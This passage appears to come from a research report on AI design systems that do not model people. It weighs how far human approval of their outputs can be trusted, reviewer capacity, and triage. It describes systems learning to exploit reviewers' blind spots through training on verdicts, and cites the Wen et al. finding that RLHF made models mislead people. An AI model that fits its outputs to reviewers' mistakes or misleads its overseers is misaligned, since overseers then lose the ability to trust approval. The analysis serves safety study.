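Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if that causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a *quantilizer*, chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a set of ordinary options. If a share h of all the options would hurt people, the chance of choosing a harmful one can't exceed h/q, even if every harmful option scores well. With h at 0.01% and q at 1%, that chance is at most 1%. If q is also 0.01%, the bound is 100% and offers no protection.

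Designs that engineers have already used are a natural source for the set of ordinary options. Most of them don't kill anyone, so using them brings some human judgment into the search without giving the system a model of people. But the system will then rarely produce anything very different from them.

Sometimes something good that the reward leaves out improves along with the reward. Pan and colleagues rewarded an agent in a video game for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the game awards points for destroying enemies. More capable agents still tended to score well in the game, because they survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints.

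Abstract outputs are safer for a different reason. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that an advanced AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. A proof about prime numbers doesn't use up anyone's road space or clean water, so it mostly avoids the competition for resources behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result. Searching for the proof does use computers and electricity, so the task also needs a fixed limit on both.

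This matters in practice because AI systems now produce mathematics that people want. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writes that language models have begun to refute long-standing conjectures and solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. These general models are far from blind to people, but their results show that theorems can be valuable.

People can restrict the output further. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a setup in which the AI's proof goes only to an automatic checker. The checker reports one bit, whether the proof is correct, and then discards the proof. Nobody reads it, so nothing hidden in it can influence people. They learn only whether the AI proved a statement they chose.

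### Ranking outputs by expected harm

Pan and colleagues' simulations compare objectives, not types of output, so any ranking of output types has to rest on argument. An output is more likely to hurt people if it affects many things they value, if protecting those things would lower the score, and if the system searches hard for a high score. Severity depends more on how many people the output reaches and whether anyone can undo the damage.

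| Type of output, lowest expected harm rate first | Expected harm rate | Severity if harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof that a machine checks and discards | Close to zero | Usually slight, but depends on the question |
| Proof that people read and use | Very low | Usually slight, occasionally extreme |
| Part or circuit with a narrow specification | Low | Moderate, and higher in medical devices or aircraft |
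| Program that controls equipment | Moderate | High, and extreme for something like a power grid |
| New molecule or material for use around people | Moderate to high | High, and extreme if it spreads or persists |
| Strongly optimized plan for a city or an economy | High | High, and extreme if nobody can reverse it |

Plans come last because almost everything people value depends on land, money and time. In the transit example, even the patients' sleep competes with journey times. Molecules rank high because a body can react badly in a huge number of ways, and a scoring rule covers only some of them. A narrow part can go wrong in fewer ways, and engineers usually know most of them.

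A category of outputs that rarely causes harm can still be unsafe to ignore. Almost no theorems hurt anyone, but a proof that contained a fast method for factoring large numbers could let attackers break much of the encryption that protects bank accounts and medical records.

How hard a system searches can also affect how harmful its output is. If a city chooses at random from the best tenth of ordinary bus timetables, it will probably get something dull and safe. If it asks for the fastest timetable that physics allows, it may get one that leaves no time for a passenger with a walking stick to board.

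## Whether approval counts for more when the system does not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argued that reviewers can put more trust in their approval of a design if the system that produced it does not model people. Such a system produces more harmful designs, but if they are right, that added trust partly makes up for this.

### The independent-audit argument

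Reviewers can provide only approval, which is an imperfect proxy for what people want. They might approve a transit plan because it would serve the city well, or because the report has attractive maps and puts the unfavorable figures in an appendix.

Some plans therefore look good but are bad. Kumar and Garrabrant expected problems wherever a plan that only looks good is easier to write than one that is good. That seems likely for transit, since improving a plan's appendix is easier than improving the railway itself.

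A system that models its reviewers can win their approval by designing a better railway or by writing a report that appeals to their habits. A system that has information only about railways can't tailor its reports to those habits, so it could fool the reviewers only by luck. Its reviewers therefore provide an *independent audit*, meaning that the system has no information about the errors in their check and can't fit its outputs to them.

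A system that aims at both quality and approval could produce a good railway with an unconvincing report, or a bad railway with a convincing one. Reviewers would reject the first, so the city would find out about that error. It wouldn't find out about the second, because its only measure of quality is the reviewers' judgement. Trial runs on invented cities don't remove the problem, since the same people judge the results, using whatever arguments and metrics the system supplies.

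Kumar and Garrabrant compared this to an exam. A student's mark is a fair guide to what she has learned if she studies the material. If she studies past papers, her mark also goes up, but the higher it gets, the less it shows how well she understands the material.

They also describe this in terms of *mutual information*, which measures how many bits one thing reveals about another. The outputs of a system that models people have more mutual information with the reviewers' judgement. This is a rather broad measure of lost independence, because a good design and a sound verdict both depend on whether the trains will run on time, and so they also share information. The audit becomes less reliable only when the system's choice of design reflects the reviewers' mistakes. Garrabrant later said that he hadn't meant mutual information as the test of whether a system models people, and that the right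 concept might not exist yet.

### The size of the effect

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an approved design is good:

P(good | approved) = ga / (ga + (1 − g)m)

Here g is the share of designs that are good, a is the share of good designs that reviewers approve, and m is the share of bad designs that they approve.

Suppose 60% of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they approve 540 good ones and 80 bad ones, so an approved design is good 87% of the time. If the system tailors its bad designs to what reviewers approve, and 80% of those pass, the reviewers approve 320 bad designs and the figure drops to 63%. That is only three percentage points better than having no review.

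A jump from 20% to 80% takes very little searching. Suppose a system can predict verdicts perfectly, and each bad design has an independent 20% chance of getting past the reviewers. If the system has seven bad designs to choose from, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.8^7, or 79%. A real system would predict less accurately, but it could search through far more than seven designs.

This also explains why Kumar and Garrabrant worried less about developers rejecting a flawed design and debugging the system. Developers might do that a few dozen times, but a search could use its own predictions of approval millions of times.

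### Trust in function and trust in harmlessness

So far we have assumed that both systems produce the same share of good designs. But a system without information about what hurts people may well produce harmful designs more often, since strong optimization tends to sacrifice whatever the objective omits. Now suppose that "good" means harmless, and that only 30% of the blind system's designs are good.

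| System | Harmless designs | Harmful designs that pass | Approved designs that are harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-blind, no extra harm | 60% | 20% | 87% |
| Models people and fits designs to reviewers | 60% | 80% | 63% |
| Human-blind, more harm | 30% | 20% | 66% |

Most of the advantage has gone. Approval is still much stronger evidence about the blind system: it raises the chance that a design is harmless from 30% to 66%, compared with 60% to 63% for the other system. But the patients beside the railway care about the final figure, which is nearly the same for both. With these numbers, approved designs from the blind system are more likely to be harmless than the other system's only if more than about 27% of the blind system's designs are harmless before review.

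The percentages are invented, so we can't use them to decide which kind of system is safer. For that, we would have to know how much not modeling people raises the harm rate, how much it lowers the miss rate, and how bad the missed designs are. A system that can fit its plans to reviewers might hide something much worse than a noisy train.

Blindness might lower the miss rate, an effect the table leaves out. A blind system has no reason to keep the noise at the hospital off its list of predicted effects, so the reviewer may be able to see the harm there. If that let reviewers catch 90% of harmful designs, the 66% would become 79%. But the system also can't draw the reviewer's attention to the noise, and the list may be very long.

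There is a more basic reason to think the independent-audit argument is weaker for harm. Kumar and Garrabrant's intuition was that approval is better evidence when the system's knowledge is "more about what is good than what looks good". A blind system fits this description when it plans for trains to run on time, because it has detailed information about brakes and signals. But it has no information about what is good or what looks good when the question is whether patients will sleep. Its ignorance keeps the reviewer's verdict independent but doesn't make the plan more likely to be harmless.

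The two questions can have very different answers for the same plan. Suppose 95% of the blind system's plans would meet the timetable and 30% are harmless, and reviewers judge both with the accuracy assumed above. An approved plan would then meet the timetable about 99% of the time and be harmless 66% of the time. The system has already worked carefully on the timetable before the reviewer checks it, but she is the only check on harm to patients.

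The transit example makes the argument seem more clear-cut than it usually is. Planners can describe much of what makes a railway good, such as speed and reliability, without mentioning anyone's opinions, but most of what makes a design harmless can't be described that way.

When a system does not model people, it therefore makes sense to treat approval of its design as stronger evidence that the design works than that it won't hurt anyone. Reviewers could give separate verdicts on whether the design works and whether it is safe for people nearby, so that nobody mistakes confidence in the engineering for confidence in its safety.

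### How information about people gets in

All of this assumes that the system is blind to people, but an independent audit doesn't require complete blindness. The system may have quite a lot of information about people as long as none of it concerns the mistakes that reviewers make. Hardly anything outside fundamental physics would qualify if the system had to be free of every trace of people.

If a map of an existing city shows most hospitals well away from the railway, a capable system might infer that there is some reason to keep them apart. Kumar and Garrabrant pointed to work by Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, and colleagues on extracting this kind of information about preferences from the state of the world. The system would then know slightly more about people, which may lead it to propose a quieter hospital, but it would not learn which pages of a report the reviewers skip.

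A collection of previously approved plans is more dangerous. Suppose the developers train the system on 200 transit plans that earlier reviewers accepted. Some of the plans contain problems the reviewers overlooked. The system cannot distinguish these problems from the plans' merits, so it would learn to produce more of both. Because every document is about trains, the developers might not think of this as giving the system a human model.

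Information about people's mistakes isn't dangerous on its own. A police analyst might train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that the detectives can spend their time on those. The model would summarize what detectives fail to solve, but it couldn't plan a crime. A design system, by contrast, already has a powerful search and lacks only the information about what its reviewers miss.

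In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano considered withholding this kind of information from AI systems. He worried that a system might learn to predict what a person would say because that is easier to learn than answering honestly. Withholding facts about people, or details of the training process, makes such predictions harder, so the system may answer honestly instead.

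He wrote in the same post that moderate leaks might be fine, but he had strong reservations about safety that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He compared this to "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a computer system by keeping its workings secret. He also thought that hiding information wouldn't prevent a related failure, in which the system translates its own picture of the world into the picture people have. Training it to answer people's questions would already provide enough information to work out how they see things.

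The same objection applies to a design system that takes requests from people. Every task description contains some evidence about what its writers notice and care about, and a more capable system can infer more from it. An upgrade might therefore let a system infer too much about people, even if its training data stay the same.

### Whether to judge the reasoning as well as the result

Reviewers could examine how a system reached its design as well as the design itself. If the reasoning behind a transit plan leaves out the people inside the buildings along the route, a reviewer might notice that sooner than one number in a table. But the system may also learn about the reviewer from her judgments of its reasoning. Garrabrant and Shah debated this trade-off in 2021.

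By then Garrabrant had a new main reason for avoiding human models. He thought people might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or people, but he had almost no hope that they could tell whether a system thinking about people meant to help or manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

Shah thought that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. His example was *iterated amplification*, a method in which people work with AI assistants to split hard problems into easier ones, and developers use the results to train a stronger system. He thought it could produce a superb physics system that had little information about people and wasn't trying to manipulate them.

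Garrabrant replied that in methods like this, people oversee the steps of the reasoning as well as the answer. The correctness of a physics answer doesn't depend on who checks it, but there may be no equally impersonal standard for whether reasoning is sensible, so feedback on reasoning carries a lot of information about the person who gives it. Shah accepted this, at least provisionally, and said he hadn't appreciated it before. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he admitted making up. For a sales or marketing system, he thought it would add only about 1%, because the task already contains so much human information.

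Shah and Garrabrant continued to disagree about whether the extra information is worth having. Without feedback on its reasoning, the system has to discover how to reason for itself, and it may end up reasoning in an alien way that people find hard to check. Shah was optimistic that good oversight would keep a system from manipulating people even if it learned about them. Garrabrant was much more pessimistic about oversight. He wasn't sure which approach was riskier, but thought the risks were different enough in kind that researchers should work on both.

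Shah also doubted that such a system would stay ignorant of people. He mostly agreed that a scientific system somewhat more intelligent than people would be safer if it had no information about them. But a far more capable system with goals of its own might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the world, including people, and it could learn about them very quickly.

Shah had made a more general objection in an earlier exchange. Building a useful system means selecting one behaviour from an enormous number, and each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities that remain. A system with few such bits will be less useful, and one with many effectively has a human model. He thought independent audits counted only slightly in favour of systems without human models. The objection is weakest for tasks like protein folding, where a laboratory measurement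 can supply most of the bits, and strongest for tasks like planning a city.

The distinction between reading a system's reasoning and giving feedback on it is useful for a harm filter. A reviewer who reads the reasoning and rejects the plan doesn't change the system unless developers use her comments to do so. A city could therefore have its reviewers read everything and keep their comments out of training, but the system wouldn't improve.

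### Removing knowledge from the training data

If blindness depends on what a system has learned, developers need a way to control what it learns. The best evidence that they can comes from experiments that removed specialist or hazardous knowledge from language models.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They wanted to keep the models from learning facts related to biological weapons. A first filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list. In some versions, a second model then checked certain flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of those in the main stage of training.

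The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. On the hazardous material, they scored no better than chance when the test didn't let them compare possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that developers had tried to make safe after training.

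But the filtered models did well on questions about the hazardous material when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a design system that learned nothing about people in training might still be able to use what last month's rejection letters reveal about the reviewers, if its instructions include those letters.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of biology. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with roughly one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as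 the models grew, at least within this range of sizes.

The finer filter matters because models can learn from small amounts of data. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a little of it. Rathi and Radford also warn that their filter may miss influential tokens that don't look medical, and that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples it misses.

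One of their side results is encouraging for human-blind design. Models without medical knowledge could still recognise medical text almost as well as unfiltered models. When the researchers trained them to refuse medical questions, the models that had individual tokens removed from their training data refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. However, they were bad at telling one medical subject from another. If the result carries over, a human-blind system might likewise be able to flag an output as involving people and pass it to a reviewer, without knowing what those people would mind. That would help in deciding what to review.

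The results of both experiments may not carry over, because the experiments removed a different kind of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but works poorly for broad tendencies such as toxic language. Knowledge of how people think isn't confined to a small share of documents. Medicine also mostly concerns bodies, which a human model doesn't represent.

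No one seems to have published an attempt to remove knowledge of people from a general model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) comes fairly close. It compares *unlearning*, or removing something from a model after training, for dangerous knowledge and for toxic language. Its central claim is that these are different problems because models represent them differently. If so, success at removing knowledge of virology is weak evidence that the same method would work for psychology.

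### What happens when verdicts come back

Even a system that does not model people at first can lose its independence through review. How quickly this happens depends on what follows a rejection.

If the system produces each design independently and developers simply discard the rejected ones, the harmful share of the approved designs stays the same however many designs the reviewers reject. When 30% of designs are harmless, reviewers approve 41% of everything they see, so they would have to review about 244 designs to approve 100. About 34 of those 100 would be harmful. The reviewers' decisions don't affect later designs, so the system can't learn to exploit their mistakes.

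Throwing designs away is less safe if every possible solution to the task is harmful. A city might demand journeys so short that the only way to achieve them is to run trains past the hospital all night. If reviewers miss 5% of harmful plans, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they approve at least one plan in n attempts is

P(at least one approved) = 1 − 0.95^n

If reviewers are right 95% of the time and the city keeps asking, the chance that they make at least one mistake is 64% after 20 attempts and 92% after 50. This is true even if nobody tries to deceive them.

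The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next. That may be about right if she misses things because she is tired. But if she understands the problem with the hospital, she will probably reject every version of the plan, however many she sees, and if she doesn't understand it, she will approve the first. Sending each new attempt to a different reviewer can make the mistakes more independent, which here makes the harmful plan more likely to be approved eventually.

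A run of rejections is evidence that something is wrong with the task. Suppose one task in ten has only harmful solutions, and 60% of the designs for the other tasks are harmless. Suppose also that reviewers approve 90% of harmless designs and 5% of harmful ones. They would reject 95% of the designs for a task with only harmful solutions and 44% of the designs for any other task. After five rejections in a row, the chance that the task has only harmful solutions rises from 10% to about 84%.

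An approval is weaker evidence of safety when it follows several rejections. A design approved on the first attempt would have less than a 5% chance of being harmful. If the reviewers reject five designs and then approve the sixth, the chance is about 34%, even though they reviewed all six equally carefully. A sensible rule would limit the number of attempts and send the task itself back for review when the limit is reached. Reviewers should also know how many earlier designs their colleagues rejected, since the current design may look ordinary.

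When developers use the rejections to fix the system, the harm rate can fall while reviewers miss a larger share of the remaining harms. Suppose 200 of the system's 1,000 designs are harmful, and reviewers catch 160 of them. The developers then remove the causes of nine-tenths of the harms caught. The next 1,000 designs include 16 harmful ones of the kind reviewers notice and, as before, 40 of the kind they miss. The harm rate has fallen from 20% to 5.6%, but the share of harmful designs that reviewers miss has risen from 20% to 71%.

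Reviewers now reject 16 harmful designs where they once rejected 160, but the number that get through hasn't changed. The developers have done nothing foolish, though they might easily mistake the drop in rejections for evidence that the system is ten times safer and needs less review.

Training the system directly on verdicts can make that number grow. In a toy model, each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of design by its approval rate. At first, 60% of designs are harmless, 35% are obviously harmful and 5% have harms that reviewers overlook. Reviewers approve 90% of the harmless designs, 5% of the obviously harmful ones and 95% of those with hidden harms. The harmless designs are approved slightly less often than those with hidden harms because their descriptions include a few drawbacks.

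| Rounds of training | Harmless | Obviously harmful | Hidden harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 1 | 89% | 3% | 8% |
| 10 | 87% | Almost none | 13% |
| 50 | 45% | Almost none | 55% |

The first round of training removes most of the harm. Designs with hidden harms then slowly displace the harmless ones, even though reviewers approve them only five percentage points more often. If reviewers approved both equally often, the share of designs with hidden harms would level off at about 8%. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether reviewers slightly prefer the harmful designs, and reviewers cannot find that out by themselves.

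The toy system has no built-in knowledge of psychology and simply tends to repeat what worked. By the end, though, its output reflects the reviewers' blind spots quite precisely, so by this report's definition it has acquired a crude model of people.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports a similar effect in language models. The study examined *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The model answered questions and wrote programs, tasks for which a computer could determine whether an answer was correct. People with relevant expertise then judged the model's answers from before and after this training.

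The key measure was how often people accepted a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues looked only at problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the trained model's mistakes might have been harder to spot just because the problems it still got wrong were harder. They concluded that the training made the models better at misleading people on both kinds of task, although nobody had intended this.

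The study used 2024 models that had learned from human text, so they had plenty of information about people before the study's training began. A system that does not model people would start with much less. The study also measured wrong answers rather than harmful designs. It is best read as evidence that approval can diverge from quality during training, but it doesn't show how fast that would happen in a system that started without a model of people.

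Theoretical work also suggests that limited observation is enough to cause problems. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) summarises a proof by Lang and colleagues about training a system on feedback from people who can see only part of what it does. Such training can lead the system to make its results look better than they are, or to put effort into impressing people instead of doing the task. A reviewer with a list of predicted effects is in the same position as these people, because she can respond only to what is on the list.

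*Observation Interference* mainly concerns a subtler case, in which an assistant that fully shares a person's goals might still obstruct information for her benefit. Not modeling people offers some protection against this, because a system with no idea of what would benefit the reviewer has no basis for deciding what she would be better off not seeing.

Developers can slow the loss of independence by limiting the feedback they get from reviewers. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so 20 verdicts carry at most 20 bits, which is still enough, in principle, to pick out one version of a system from about a million. Written reasons carry far more information, and developers need them to improve the next design, so a city that wants better designs has to give up some independence.

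It can, however, keep some reviewers in reserve. One group could work with the developers and explain every rejection, while a second group judges only finished designs and never gives its reasons. If the second group starts finding harms that the first has stopped reporting, the system has probably adapted to the first group. Each time the developers change the system in response to the second group's verdicts, though, those verdicts become a little less independent. The second group will also miss any harm that both groups are bad at noticing.

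## How many outputs people can review

A city may struggle to staff one group of reviewers, let alone a second group kept in reserve. The owner of a design system can increase its output by renting more computers, but people read at roughly the same speed however much there is to read.

### Reviewer hours

Suppose a system produces 1,000 designs a day for the city's trains and stations, and a reviewer needs two hours to judge each one, for a total of 2,000 hours of work a day. If a person can read closely for about six hours a day, the city needs about 333 reviewers. If it employs 20, they have 120 hours a day in total, enough to judge 60 designs, or 6%.

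The city could hold back the other 940 designs or release them unreviewed. It could instead divide the 120 hours among all 1,000 designs, which allows about seven minutes for each. The table is based on four assumed rates: 1% of the designs are harmful, a two-hour review misses 20% of the harmful ones, a seven-minute review misses 60% of them, and either review wrongly rejects 10% of the harmless ones.

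| Policy | Designs released per day | Harmful designs among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review 60 and hold back the rest | 54 | 0.12 |
| Review 60 and release the rest | 994 | 9.5 |
| Skim all 1,000 | 897 | 6 |

If the city holds back the designs nobody has reviewed, a harmful one gets through about once every eight days. If it releases them, more than nine of the ten harmful designs the system produces each day get through, so the reviewers prevent less than 5% of the harm. Skimming prevents more harm than this second policy unless it misses more than about 95% of harmful designs. But some harms, such as a sealant that slowly breaks down into something toxic, take an hour to find, and a seven-minute review would miss them every time.

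Holding designs back is the only one of these policies under which a person properly judges every design the city uses. But after a year of 250 working days, 235,000 designs would be waiting, and the 20 reviewers would need nearly 16 years to clear them. In effect, the city would get 60 designs a day from the system. That may still be worth having, but if one of the waiting designs is a better brake, people could die for lack of it. Everyone who wants a waiting design also has a reason to press for quicker reviews.

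The city might choose to review the 60 designs with the highest scores, since those look the most valuable. The harm rate among them could be well above 1%, because a hard search for a high score tends to sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. If 10% of them were harmful, reviewers with the same miss rate would let through more than one harmful design a day, even though the city holds back every design they haven't read.

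### Choosing what to read closely

*Triage* means choosing which outputs get close review and which get little or none. People who can't read everything usually get help with this from whoever produced the work. For example, an architect who submits forty drawings can point out the one that moves a fire exit.

A human-blind system can't provide this help, because it has no information about which of its designs matter to people. It might return a new bracket for the luggage rack and a new lock for the train doors in the same format, with equally long lists of physical effects. The reviewers have to sort the designs themselves. At ten minutes each, sorting 1,000 designs takes 167 hours, which is more than the 20 reviewers have. At three minutes each, it takes 50 hours and leaves enough time to read 35 designs closely. But three minutes may be too short to notice that the new lock stops the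 doors from opening from the inside if the power fails.

An automatic rule for choosing which designs to review would take less work. But even if a system that does not model people could flag the designs that involve them, it would flag almost every railway design. The city would need a rule that picks out a small share of the designs without relying on knowledge of what people object to.

Reviewers could read the designs with the largest physical effects first, in line with Yudkowsky's proposal. When they are short of time, each needless check this causes takes two hours they could have spent on a dangerous design. For example, the system might propose a handrail alloy that leaves a tiny trace of nickel on each passenger's hand. Nickel is a common cause of skin allergies, but by physical size this effect would rank far below digging a harmless drainage ditch.

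The city could instead write a list of output types that don't need close review. The list might include any change of less than five seconds to the timing of a pedestrian crossing. Most such changes are harmless, but cutting four seconds from the crossing outside a retirement home could leave slow walkers in the road when the traffic starts. The rule would also let the system cut another four seconds the next month. A system that searches for shorter journeys could make both cuts for that purpose, with no intention of evading review.

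Random sampling doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what is dangerous, so it can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to list. It is much worse at stopping a particular harmful design. If one of the day's 1,000 designs is a pipe sealant that poisons drinking water, a random sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it.

A day's output can also contain many harmful designs even when the reviewed sample has none. If reviewers who never make mistakes find nothing wrong with 60 designs, the harm rate could still be almost 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, or nearly 50 harmful designs that day. If they review 60 designs a day for 20 days and find nothing wrong, the upper limit falls to about 0.25%, or two or three harmful designs a day.

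These rules work better together. The city could spend most of its hours on types of design that people already think are dangerous, and keep a fixed share for random draws from the permitted list, which would eventually reveal a mistake in the list. It would still release most of the listed designs unread. A second AI system that does model people might sort the designs better, but it would bring back the knowledge of people that the first system's designers left out.

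### When a reviewer needs advice

Two hours may not be enough if the reviewer needs help. To judge the pipe sealant, she might have to know how it breaks down in hot water, and the quickest way to find out may be to ask another AI system. Someone then has to judge that system's answer, and may need more advice to do so.

Christiano warned on Arbital that this kind of chain could make human effort grow exponentially, rather than by a fixed factor such as a hundred.

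The growth depends on how many further reviews each review creates. Call that number b. After n layers of advice, the total number of reviews for one design is

1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ

If b is 3, three layers of advice require 40 reviews, or 80 hours at two hours each. Five layers require 364 reviews, or 728 hours. But if b is less than 1, the total never exceeds 1/(1 − b), however many layers there are. At b = 0.5, a design needs at most two reviews on average, and at b = 0.9, at most ten.

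So Christiano's argument is strongest when the average review creates more than one further review. The chain stops whenever a reviewer can get her answer from a laboratory measurement or a reference book, and one answer about the sealant may serve every design that uses it. The city could also keep b low by rejecting any design that needs too much advice. But it would then reject the most unfamiliar designs, which may be the main reason for using such a capable system.

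An AI system that does not model people can't predict their verdicts on its designs, so its owners have to pay for human reviews or use fewer designs. Christiano's pseudo-genie would predict those verdicts and save people the work of reviewing.

Checking that the system does not model people takes reviewers' time too. If a behaviorist genie proposed a new human-modelling domain every second, as in Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, people would have to make 86,400 checks a day. Even at one minute each, these checks would occupy 240 people working six-hour days.

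He gave this rate as a bad case, not a forecast, and it applies to checks of what the system thinks about, not of its designs. But a city that needs both kinds of check may have to use the same people for both. If checking that the system does not model people takes two hours of each reviewer's day, the 20 reviewers can judge 40 designs instead of 60.

However, Hubinger has pointed out that human involvement is cheap where decisions are few and important. The city might choose a new railway line once a decade. If 200 people each spend 60 hours reviewing the plan, at $100 an hour, the review costs $1.2 million. That is about 0.1% of the budget for a $1 billion line, and the city could afford ten times as much if reviewers needed advice. But a two-hour review of a luggage bracket costs $200, which may be more than the new bracket saves.

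This suggests using human-blind systems for a small number of valuable designs. However, a plan the council votes on as one decision may contain thousands of smaller choices, such as the width of the gap at each platform, and any of them might hurt someone. At two hours each, the 12,000 hours of review would cover 6,000 choices.

### A software company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened when output outgrew review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged *pull requests*. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

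The company's average active developer opened about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Total pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
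| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the shares in the table apply to the company's whole output, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

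Close review didn't get faster, either. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase. He and his colleagues concluded that the company kept pace by letting work bypass close human review. This corresponds to the city choosing to review some designs carefully and release many others without close review.

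This did no obvious damage. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues described as essentially flat. Perhaps automated review caught the mistakes that people no longer looked for, or perhaps the earlier human reviews hadn't been catching many. A high merge rate is also weak evidence of quality once approval becomes easier to get, and He and colleagues warned that neither measure captures incidents or defects that nobody has fixed.

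Reverts would be an even worse measure of harm to people. Developers revert a change when it breaks something they care about. If a city's new timetable software works as designed but keeps hospital patients awake, the developers may never hear about it.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, show a similar lack of review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code also got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. If these contributors are more likely to misunderstand the program, their pull requests should get more scrutiny than those of core members.

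AI-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, the number of rounds didn't change, but pull requests attributed to AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

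The developers used general AI models, which do model people, and the reviewers mainly checked whether the code worked. The company's experience is therefore useful evidence about how reviewers respond to a heavier load, but it doesn't show how many harmful designs they would miss.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI published the 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026, claiming progress on 372 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. A referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need nearly 14 years to read them all.

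Even choosing what to read was hard. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found the list of abstracts overwhelming, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had been formally verified by computer.

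OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 more, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the discovery of the sign error to OpenAI's internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

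The way the error spread suggests another triage rule, which is to review first whatever many other outputs depend on. A human-blind system could apply this rule, because counting the designs that use a certain sealant takes no knowledge of people. The rule would still miss a dangerous design that nothing else uses.

In mathematics, an even better rule is to sort results by whether a computer has checked their proofs. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, and about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection have Lean versions, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, noted that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. People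 could then have spent their time on those results or looked for errors among the rest.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection in which the Lean version leaves out the manuscript's requirement that an object be two-dimensional. For one large theorem, though, a tool picked out only 14 of 227 connected items for this kind of check, or about 6%, the same share of designs that the city's 20 reviewers can read. The tool can narrow the work down because the items have explicit logical connections, whereas nothing similar links a handrail alloy to the passengers who are allergic to it.

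Reviewers can make mistakes even with this smaller task. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that people wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 published theorem statements, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them.

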